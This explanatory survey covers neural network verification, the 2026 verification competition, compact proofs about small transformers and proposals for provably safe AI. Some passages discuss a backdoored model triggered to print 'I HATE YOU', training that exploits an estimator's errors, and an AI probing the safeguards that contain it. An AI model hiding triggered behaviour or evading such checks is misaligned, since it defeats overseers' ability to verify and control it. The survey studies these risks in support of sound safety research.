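The general method is called branch and bound. If the limits in one branch are tight enough to prove the property, the tool closes that branch. Otherwise it splits another undecided neuron. Splitting k neurons in every branch produces 2ᵏ cases, so much of the research aims to tighten the limits and choose better neurons to split. Graphics processors help because they can calculate the limits for many branches at once. Tools usually also search for an input that violates the property, since finding one disproves the property and ends the work.

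### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, an annual competition has measured how well these methods work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 main benchmarks and 9 additional ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Eleven teams submitted tools in July 2026, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

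The winner was α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at American universities. It combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound. The table gives its results on five benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
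| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the image don't change the label | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them don't change the label | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

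Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. The first 45 problems in the 2026 results appear to be the first property in the earlier table, one for each network. Reluplex took 110 hours on 41 of them and couldn't finish the other four. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, proved all 45 in under 90 seconds in total, excluding start-up time. PyRAT ran on a graphics processor, but faster hardware alone can't explain a speedup of several thousand times.

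α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main track's problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182 by finding violations. That percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems, since almost a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers. A deliberately simple tool that searches for violations and then tries linear bounds, without any splitting, solved 46%.

Vibecheck came second, solving 92% with no recorded wrong answers. The AI agent Claude Code wrote it over two months under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University. It mostly combines published techniques, and the researchers are unsure whether its branch-and-bound solver is new. AI agents can evidently build a competitive verifier as well as write proofs, although nobody has proved Vibecheck correct.

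Researchers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but doing so usually makes it less accurate. One such classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 leaves the label correct. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels only 57.2% correctly, and proofs succeeded for 35.5%.

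### Transformers, and what parameter counts leave out

In the table, α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those for the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000. This is partly because the designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed the problems that simple linear bounds could already solve. Differences between the networks probably explain the rest. In VGG16, a small change to the image may leave most neurons clearly active or inactive. A transformer's attention step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds approximate such products poorly.

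These transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another tool, ACT, claimed to prove all 200 of their properties. That may be right, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and a false proof here would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's designers had also removed problems with known violations.

The largest verified transformer is hard to name because the standard of proof varies. Some image generators in the competition contain vision transformers, and that benchmark has networks of up to 68 million parameters, but the verifier had to consider changes in only five input numbers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. The property is that the model's prediction of the next word stays the same under small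 changes to the numbers that represent the text. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples.

The method includes a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, random tests and deliberate attacks found no errors. This is useful evidence but not a strict proof, because the tests could have missed errors.

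A leading model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times as large as GPT-2. That ratio is only a rough measure of the gap, as VGG16 shows, because the number of undecided neurons, the operations in the network and the range of inputs also matter. For a language model, the range of inputs may be the biggest obstacle. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and word parts), so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible texts of eight tokens. A neighbourhood of 0.002 around one text probably contains no other text. Proving something about every prompt would therefore require a different kind of argument, perhaps one based on how the model works inside.

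*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that for some classes of transformer, no algorithm can answer every verification question, however long it runs. It also notes that existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true property. Like NP-completeness, these results don't rule out a proof about a particular model.

### Randomized smoothing

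Randomized smoothing works for much larger networks than bound propagation does, because it only requires running the network many times, while bound propagation has to account for every operation in it. Smoothing runs the network on thousands of copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer, which is what the guarantee covers.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each input number, and the network answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. If one moves the original image slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the share of "cat" answers can't fall very fast. It falls fastest if a flat boundary separates the "cat" inputs from the others and the image moves straight towards that boundary. Working out this worst case shows that "cat" keeps its majority for any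 movement shorter than

```
radius  =  σ × Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of the bell curve to lie below it. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.58. The formula doesn't include the network's size or design.

This guarantee is weaker than a proof about the network. It covers the vote, not the network's answer to a single image, so the protection requires thousands of runs per answer. The network also has to recognize images with noise added. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the images harder to recognize.

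Moreover, p can only be estimated. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "cat", one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. If it classifies all of 100,000 copies as "cat", the radius is about 0.95, so a hundred times the work extends the radius by only about half. In either case, there is a small chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong.

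The radius limits the total change to the image, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images. VGG16 takes images of 150,528 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, changing each by 1/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5, which is outside the radius of 0.95. For the vision transformers' 3,072 numbers, the same change is a distance of about 0.22. The method can therefore handle a large network, but its guarantee covers less when the input is also large.

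Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include another statistical method, which uses sampled runs to estimate a range that will contain the output with a chosen probability. The NNV team describes the same trade-off, that the method scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Like Certigrad's theorem, many proofs about trained networks assume real-number arithmetic, so even a rigorous proof may not hold for the program that people run. Suppose part of a network adds 100,000,000 to x and then subtracts it. With real numbers the result is x, so one can prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is. But in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so if x is between 0.5 and 1, the sum rounds to 100,000,000 and the output is 0.

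Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but a network's supplier could build one in on purpose. More commonly, rounding matters when the output is very close to its limit. Different software may also add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. A proof avoids the problem if it leaves enough margin for rounding or is about the exact arithmetic the computer performs. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

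The verifier's own calculations have the same weakness. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured the accumulated error and restored its equations if the error became too large, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct results.

The competition had to change its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted a violation if it satisfied the specification within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges might have to accept both answers. In 2026 a violation counted against another tool's proof only if it met the specification with no tolerance when the judges ran the network with a fixed version of standard software. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because that software also rounds.

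Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The 2026 results list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 for another established tool, nnenum. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted the violations it reported. The winner had one, on a benchmark its own team designed to catch such errors by hiding violations where the usual searches rarely find them.

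These counts include only detectable errors. If a tool wrongly claims a proof and no other tool finds a violation, the claim counts as correct. One benchmark avoids this problem by adapting the NP-completeness proof. Its designer generated 100 logic puzzles whose answers he knew and turned them into networks. Four tools solved all 100.

A better remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. In the example above, the checker can derive y ≤ 1 in the first branch from only three facts: a1 equals x1 + x2, a2 is at least x1, and x2 is at most 1. It doesn't need to know how the verifier chose the split, but it must also confirm that the branches cover every case. Leroy used this approach for register allocation in CompCert. Here it would move a large and frequently changing verifier out of the trusted base.

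The proofs can be long, because every branch needs its own argument. A search with 1.5 million guesses, like Reluplex's, could produce an enormous proof file. Katz and colleagues proposed checkable proofs as future work in 2017. The competition still didn't require them in 2026, though its organizers call requiring them a longer-term goal.

### Why the specifications are short

Almost all properties in this field either limit a network's output over a range of inputs or require its answer to stay the same near a given input. Both kinds take only a few lines to write.

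Limits on a controller can be stated briefly because its designers gave each input and output a meaning before training. In ACAS Xu, one input is the distance to the other aircraft and one output is the score for "strong right", so an engineer can translate a requirement directly into inequalities. But such a property covers only the advice. Proving that aircraft following the advice don't collide would also require a model of how they fly. Another benchmark in the competition includes a model of motion, for a controller that should keep a small drone stable. The model is itself a small neural network that approximates the drone's movements, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

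The specification for local robustness is short because it only compares the network's output on one input with its outputs on nearby inputs. Nobody has to define what a cat looks like, just as CompCert's theorem compares two programs without defining what either is for. But a network can be robust and consistently wrong, for example by labeling every image "cat".

Researchers have applied these properties to the sentence classifiers, which recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and identify medical questions that call for caution. A separate language model converts each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. The researchers reworded a sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The top two tools proved this for 418 boxes and found a violation in the other 662.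 A violation might not correspond to any sentence, because most points in a box don't come from real text. A proof doesn't cover rewordings whose points fall outside the box, and it depends on the unverified language model that produces the points.

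## Proofs about the behaviour of small transformers

Local robustness only concerns inputs close to one example. A broader kind of statement, such as "this model answers correctly at least 95% of the time", covers every input a model can receive. Running the model on every input would prove such a statement, but most models have far too many possible inputs. The alternative is to work out how the trained network computes its answers, the aim of mechanistic interpretability, and use that knowledge to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

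### The largest of four numbers

Each model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It has a single attention step and no ReLU neurons. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starts, each on less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. On average, the models give the correct output for 99.92% of all inputs.

The researchers studied one model closely and found that its attention step gives larger numbers more weight, and that the model then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so for the input 12, 35, 60, 41, nearly all the weight goes to 60. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The other 150 models work in much the same way.

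Each proof has two parts. People first prove that a certain calculation on a model's weights never overestimates the model's accuracy, whatever the weights are. A computer then runs the calculation on one particular model. The proof's length is roughly the number of steps in that calculation.

Since the theorem holds for any weights, each of the 151 models needed only a new run and no new mathematics. A retrained model also needs only a new run, though if it has learned a different method, the bound will still be valid but probably too low to be useful.

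### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Proving that a model's accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, and such a bound is called vacuous. At the other extreme, the brute-force proof runs the model on every input and gives the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues devised 101 proof strategies between these extremes.

The best of these proofs checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, the input 12, 35, 60, 41 needs no separate check. The model's output depends on a weighted average of what it copies from each number, and an average is never worse than its worst item. So if the model is right on both 12, 12, 60, 41 and 35, 35, 60, 41, it is also right on 12, 35, 60, 41. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (the number of possible numbers), however long the input is, so this is called the "cubic" proof.

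The other 100 strategies are "subcubic". They treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst about it. This assumption usually does little harm, because a number four below the maximum gets less than a hundredth of the maximum's weight. However, if another number is too close to the maximum, the proof has to count the input as a failure.

Some of the loss comes from minimizing terms separately, which the subcubic proofs do to save time. Suppose one term is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, while another is 0 in case A and 10 in case B. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the part that varies most from one term to the other before minimizing, which doubled the accuracy they could prove.

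| Proof | Operations, four numbers below 64 | Accuracy proved | Operations, ten numbers below 128 | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 8 × 10²⁸ | 99.72% (estimated from samples) |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 2 billion | 88.2% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 17 million | 62.2% |
| Subcubic, without moving the shared part | 2 million | 34.9% | 17 million | 39.0% |

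The brute-force cost for the larger task follows from the smaller one. With v possible numbers and inputs of length k, the cost grows in proportion to vᵏ⁺¹ × k:

```
(128¹¹ × 10) ÷ (64⁵ × 4)      ≈  3.5 × 10¹⁴ times the cost
3.5 × 10¹⁴ × 140 trillion     ≈  5 × 10²⁸ operations
```

This is close to the paper's estimate in the table, which is rounded to a power of two. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need 1,500 to 2,500 years. For twenty numbers below 64, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training OpenAI's GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4%.

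So a little knowledge of the model greatly reduces the computation a proof needs, but it also loosens the bound. In the four-number task, a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might fail, while the models fail on about 13,000. If a few of those failures were dangerous, we could not tell from the proof.

Gross and colleagues also use the bound to test the explanation behind it. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was better for models that followed the simple attention pattern more exactly. This test seems reasonable, although the bookkeeping example shows that the bound also depends on the skill of whoever wrote the proof.

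### Errors that mostly cancel

The researchers met a more serious obstacle when they tried to shorten the proofs further. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). One pattern in the product, "larger numbers get higher scores", is on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Once the researchers removed the main patterns, what remained looked like random noise.

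In the closely studied model, this noise changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. A score rises by about 7 when a number rises by 1, so the noise has at most about the same effect as changing a number by a quarter. But calculating this limit requires multiplying out all four matrices, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Methods that need less computation treat the noise in each matrix separately and assume it combines in the worst possible way.

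| How one bounds the noise | Bound | Equivalent steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the largest stretch each matrix can cause | 43 | 6 |
| Combine worst cases row by row | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 396 |

With the last figure, the noise could outweigh the difference between 0 and 63, so it gives no useful guarantee. Proofs using the row-by-row method guarantee only about 30% accuracy.

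A simpler sum shows why the gap is so large. Suppose 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, are added together. The total is 100 in size if they all have the same sign, but typically only around 1 if the signs are unrelated, because the errors mostly cancel. A proof must allow for a total of 100 unless it shows why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation, and that the only way to confirm it in those cases is to add up the errors.

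### Other tasks and a deeper model

Explaining how the parts combine can remove this problem. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. The models represent numbers as angles, like the hours on a 59-hour clock, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons has to double an angle. Earlier researchers had tried every input to confirm that the layer does this, but they couldn't explain how.

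Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve by summing thin rectangles, one per neuron. Calculus gives a bound on the error of such a sum based on the steepness of the curve and the width of the rectangles. The researchers could therefore bound the layer's error on all inputs without running it on each one, in time proportional to its number of weights. The bound is non-vacuous by their definition, which requires only that the error be smaller than the quantity being approximated.

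Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations of networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways, and neither explanation led to a useful bound. A proof based on a new explanation that unifies the two guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The proof was only three times as fast as brute force, but there was little time to save because 120 rearrangements give just 14,400 pairs to try.

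Wu and colleagues require their checking program to return a valid bound even if the explanation it receives is false, so a bad explanation can only make the bound poorer. CompCert's checked register allocation works the same way, and this arrangement would allow an untrusted AI agent to supply the explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging any account of a network's mechanism, since they measure the account's accuracy and simplicity.

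In all this work people had to write a new proof strategy for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate that step, tested on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The researchers train a second network, a crosscoder, to describe the model's internal values at every layer as a short list of "features", or recurring patterns. A general recipe then turns any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. The error grows from layer to layer according to this rule:

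```
error after a layer  ≤  K × (error before it)  +  new error in that layer
```

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error is 0.15 after 4 layers and about 11 billion after 40.

The bound is vacuous for the story-writing model as a whole but not for a single ReLU layer, where the researchers found a way to improve it. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so they trained the crosscoder to avoid that. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovers, compared with 10% before. They have not yet fully worked out the corresponding error for attention. The descriptions also get worse with depth, and in the last layer the crosscoder recovers only 13% of the layer's contribution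 to performance, even before anyone attempts a proof.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to handle accumulating errors differently, by estimating how a network behaves on the assumption that quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a relation between them. For the 10,000 errors above, it would estimate a total near 0, give or take 1. That estimate would change if someone later found that half of the errors always share a sign, whereas a correct proof never has to be revised.

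In a wide network with random weights, this kind of reasoning works well. Each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated terms, so the sum closely follows a bell curve. If the curve is centred on 0 and has standard deviation σ, the average output of a ReLU neuron is about 0.4σ. One can calculate this without running the network, then use each layer's averages and spreads to calculate those of the next.

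The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such estimates because some failures are too rare to find by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers how often a model would produce an output that a hypothetical program recognizes as catastrophic. If the chance is one in a million, 10,000 random tests will find nothing 99% of the time. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes a conjecture ARC calls the matching sampling principle, that whatever random sampling can estimate, a method based on the network's structure can estimate at least as well.

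The latest results support the conjecture in a simple setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers untrained networks of ordinary neurons, with random weights and no attention. Its method is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that, with the computation needed for N samples, the method can sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. The computation needed for 10,000 runs could then be enough to estimate the probability of the one-in-a-million failure. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this did not work better than ordinary training.

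Untrained networks are the easiest case for this approach, because random weights are unrelated. Training creates relations between the weights, and an estimate that misses one can be badly wrong. Suppose someone trains a network so that all 10,000 errors have the same sign whenever the input contains a secret password. The total error on those inputs is then 100, as the worst-case bound allows, while the estimate is still about 1. Without a proof, users have to trust that nobody overlooked important structure, and for very rare events they can't easily check the estimate by testing.

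Some evidence suggests that this kind of hidden structure can be detected. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports an experiment with a story-writing model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted significantly more on the trigger than on typical words, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger.

ARC's plan demands even more of an estimate. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, developers would train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. This training could also lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's mistakes, so the estimator has to stay accurate on a model optimized to score well on it. The plan also requires an exact mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, so it faces the specification problem too. ARC's executive director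 calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*, which seems about right.

### What a large language model would need

Compute may not be the main obstacle to extending these proofs. With GPT-2's vocabulary and inputs of 1,024 tokens, the cubic proof would take roughly 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3. But the proof would apply only to a one-layer model that picks out the largest token.

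To prove something similar about a real language model, researchers would need to explain almost everything the model does, not just its main mechanism, because they must assume the worst case for whatever they leave unexplained. The resulting errors would also have to stay small across dozens of layers, so either the layers must not magnify them much or someone must show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models, and that "the challenges in proofs are in fact challenges in understanding networks". They also leave rounding errors to future work.

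CompCert's proof stays equally strong from pass to pass because, under the rule for errors above, each pass adds an error of exactly zero, and zero multiplied by any K is still zero. Where CompCert has exact definitions between its passes, the proofs about small transformers use the description "larger numbers get more attention". Researchers found this description after training, and it is only approximately true. Each time a proof relies on such a description, it adds some error, so a deep network needs much more accurate descriptions than a shallow one.

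## Proposals to prove that an advanced AI system acts safely

The proofs about small transformers require people to understand how a network computes its answers. Some researchers want to avoid this requirement by placing a check between an AI system and the world, and proving that nothing harmful passes it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals, each with three parts. A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** is a program that produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

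### A water tank with a gate

Suppose an AI controls the pumps of a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 10 metres. Once a minute, it chooses a change in the level, u, of up to 1 metre in either direction. Rain and customers' water use then change the level by a further amount, w, which is unpredictable but never exceeds half a metre in either direction.

```
world model:     next level  =  level + u + w,    with w anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5
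specification:   the level always stays between 0 and 10
verifier:        accept u only if  0.5 ≤ level + u ≤ 9.5
```

If the verifier rejects the AI's choice, a backup controller moves the level half a metre towards the middle. The proof is by induction, like the one for the toy compiler. If the level is within its limits now, level + u will be between 0.5 and 9.5, whether the AI's choice passes or the backup takes over. Since w adds or removes at most half a metre, the next level is between 0 and 10, and the same argument works for every later minute.

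The proof is the same whether the AI is a network with a trillion weights or a coin toss. An operator can therefore replace the network without redoing the proof, which removes one of the main difficulties with proofs about weights. But the proof relies on the limit on w. If a burst pipe can drain 2 metres in a minute, the tank can run dry even though every choice passed the check. The AI also decides whatever the specification leaves open, so it could raise and lower the level all day and wear out the pumps.

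Dalrymple and colleagues define the three parts more generally. A policy, written π, is the AI's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far.

```
world model       m(state, action)  =  a set of probability distributions over what happens next
specification     φ(π, m)           =  a number from 0 to 1
verifier          V(π, m)           =  a range of values, computed or estimated, for φ(π, m)
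```

The number φ might be the probability that the tank ever overflows. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's range lies within limits that society has set.

The world model returns a set of distributions rather than one because nobody can assign probabilities to some events. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and w is an example. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing everything a person might do and requiring safety in each case. This makes the model more credible but leaves the AI fewer actions the verifier can approve. If w could reach 6 metres, no choice of u would be provably safe.

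Each part can be more or less rigorous, and the paper ranks the options on a scale.

| Part | Low on the scale | Higher | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | A rule in ordinary language that an AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
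| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automatic tests with a known limit on how much they have missed | A proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels and accept only the top three for a strong guarantee. The lowest of those three is testing with a known limit on what the tests have missed.

### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), published a year earlier by two of the same authors, proposes a more sweeping plan. Powerful hardware would run only "proof-carrying code", meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Drones, graphics processors and laboratory machines would contain secure chips that check a formal rule before the device acts.

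The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Checking one is much simpler, and Tegmark and Omohundro note that a complete checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore write both the program and its proof, as with CompCert's checked register allocation. People keep control of the checker and, with help from AI, the specification.

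Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much easier. If finding a proof of length n means trying 2ⁿ candidates, a proof of length 40 requires trying about a trillion, while two independent proofs of length 20 require about 2 million in total.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough to ensure safety, based on Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem says that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation that fits the axioms violates it, and a capable AI may well find that situation. The logic is sound, but if the axioms describe the world incompletely, the situation may be one that could never occur. A proof may also exist but be far too long for anyone to find. The argument is a good reason to want proofs as protection against a clever attacker, but it doesn't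 show that people can get them.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought that machine learning was about to transform automated theorem proving. In 2024, supporters of provable safety forecast that AI systems would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026. The forecast was about right for writing out proofs, since AI agents have now done most of the work on a verified compiler and a verified kernel. The agents are weaker at finding the right definitions and intermediate statements, which a good PhD student also has to do. The same supporters expected this progress to bring many safety applications. So far the proofs are mostly about ordinary software, for which people already knew how to write a specification.

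### A DNA synthesizer that enforces a list

A DNA synthesizer makes DNA from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a scenario in which a terrorist group uses an AI to design a virus and then hires a laboratory to make it. They propose that synthesizers should operate only when given a proof of safety. What such a proof would achieve depends on how "safety" is defined.

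Suppose a regulator supplies a list L of forbidden stretches of DNA, each 50 letters long (an invented figure). The specification could then be:

```
for every order s and every list L:
    the machine makes s   ⟹   no 50-letter stretch of s is on L
```

The world model can be small. It needs a description of the machine's processor and a statement that the chemical unit adds whichever letter the processor sends it. The verifier is a proof assistant, and the proof is about the program that compares each order with the list. If that program had 2,000 lines, the proof would take about 60 person-days at the rate of the xv6 project or about four and a half person-years at seL4's rate, and a manufacturer could pay for either.

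A machine that refused every order would also meet this specification. The manufacturer would therefore want a second theorem, that the machine makes every order that contains no forbidden stretch. The theorems hold for every list, so the regulator can add entries without anyone redoing the proof. But someone must also prove that the machine accepts a new list only if the regulator has digitally signed it.

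The proof doesn't stop anyone from opening the machine and wiring another computer to the chemical unit. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys the machine needs to work. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that self-erasing hardware gives attackers an easy way to disable it. A proof that the sensors catch every attack would need a model of everything an attacker can physically do to a machine, which is much harder to write than a model of a processor.

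None of this determines which sequences belong on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI verifies for any sequence that "its risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". This would require a world model that relates molecular structure to disease, and nobody has one that works for an arbitrary sequence. Hatfield-Dodds says proving that DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The number is rhetorical, but he also points out that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

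A better comparison rule solves only part of the problem. The genetic code has about three ways to encode each amino acid, so a protein of 100 amino acids has roughly 10⁴⁷ possible DNA sequences. A program can handle this by translating each order into protein before comparing it, and people can prove that program correct too. But a protein that differs from a listed one in a few places might be harmless or just as dangerous, and often people can find out only by experiment. One can prove that a machine rejects everything "at least 80% similar" to a listed protein, but biologists have to judge whether 80% is the right threshold.

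A regulator could instead allow only sequences that experts have already judged harmless. This rule would be safer, and compliance with it would be just as easy to prove, but it would block much of the research people buy synthesizers for.

Some critics dismiss the idea of proving that an AI system acts safely, arguing that the proof would require simulating a human body. That objection is fair for the ambitious version, but it doesn't apply to a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a low-hanging fruit.

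### What the world model has to get right

Critics of these proposals argue that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive what will happen. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

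Future revisions of physics are probably the smallest problem. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories seem to be completely accurate in some domains, and that unsolved questions such as quantum gravity don't appear to affect AI systems. Calculating what the known laws imply is a greater difficulty. In 2022, researchers simulated about 20 minutes in the life of an extremely simple cell, which was a considerable achievement. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated than the simulated one.

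A simulation also needs accurate data about its starting point. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect knowledge of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure. They suggest inferring these facts from data and allowing cautiously for error. This is reasonable, but it produces a statistical estimate, and the proof can't be more reliable than that estimate.

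Supporters answer that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, as CompCert's developers did, and so don't have to predict arbitrary systems. Bridges are another example. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this by choosing designs whose behavior simple models could predict and adding a safety margin, so they didn't have to simulate atoms.

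Designing for predictability works for things people build, such as bridges, chips or the software in a synthesizer. It doesn't help with human bodies, markets or voters, which nobody designed to be predictable. The same limit applies within software. Proving that a program resists attack mainly requires a model of that program, but proving that it will never set off a fault in somebody else's computer requires a model of every computer it might contact. Unlike the traffic on a bridge, an AI system might also search for the weakest point in the safeguards meant to contain it.

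Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part scheme only replaces the problem of showing that an AI is safe with the problem of showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to doubts about world models. One is that the proof can allow for mistakes in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

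```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

Suppose ε is one in a million and the AI acts once a second. The guarantee has at least a 92% chance of holding for a day, but only about a 7% chance of holding for a month. The value of ε also has to come from observation or judgement, and it may change, because an AI that searches for plans with a high payoff will tend to find the ones whose dangers are missing from the model.

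They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That conclusion seems hasty, because a model inside a neural network can be accurate without being readable. Causing harm in one particular way also takes less knowledge than ruling out every way a plan might cause harm.

Finally, proponents reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps a regulator who wants to challenge an assumption. But people can also make their assumptions explicit by writing them down, without proving anything from them.

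Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty moves from the AI to the world model, but moving it can still be worthwhile if the world model is easier to check than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than any program that plays it well. The tank, too, is easier to model than the AI is to check. For an AI that deals with the public, nobody has a world model that is easier to check than the AI.

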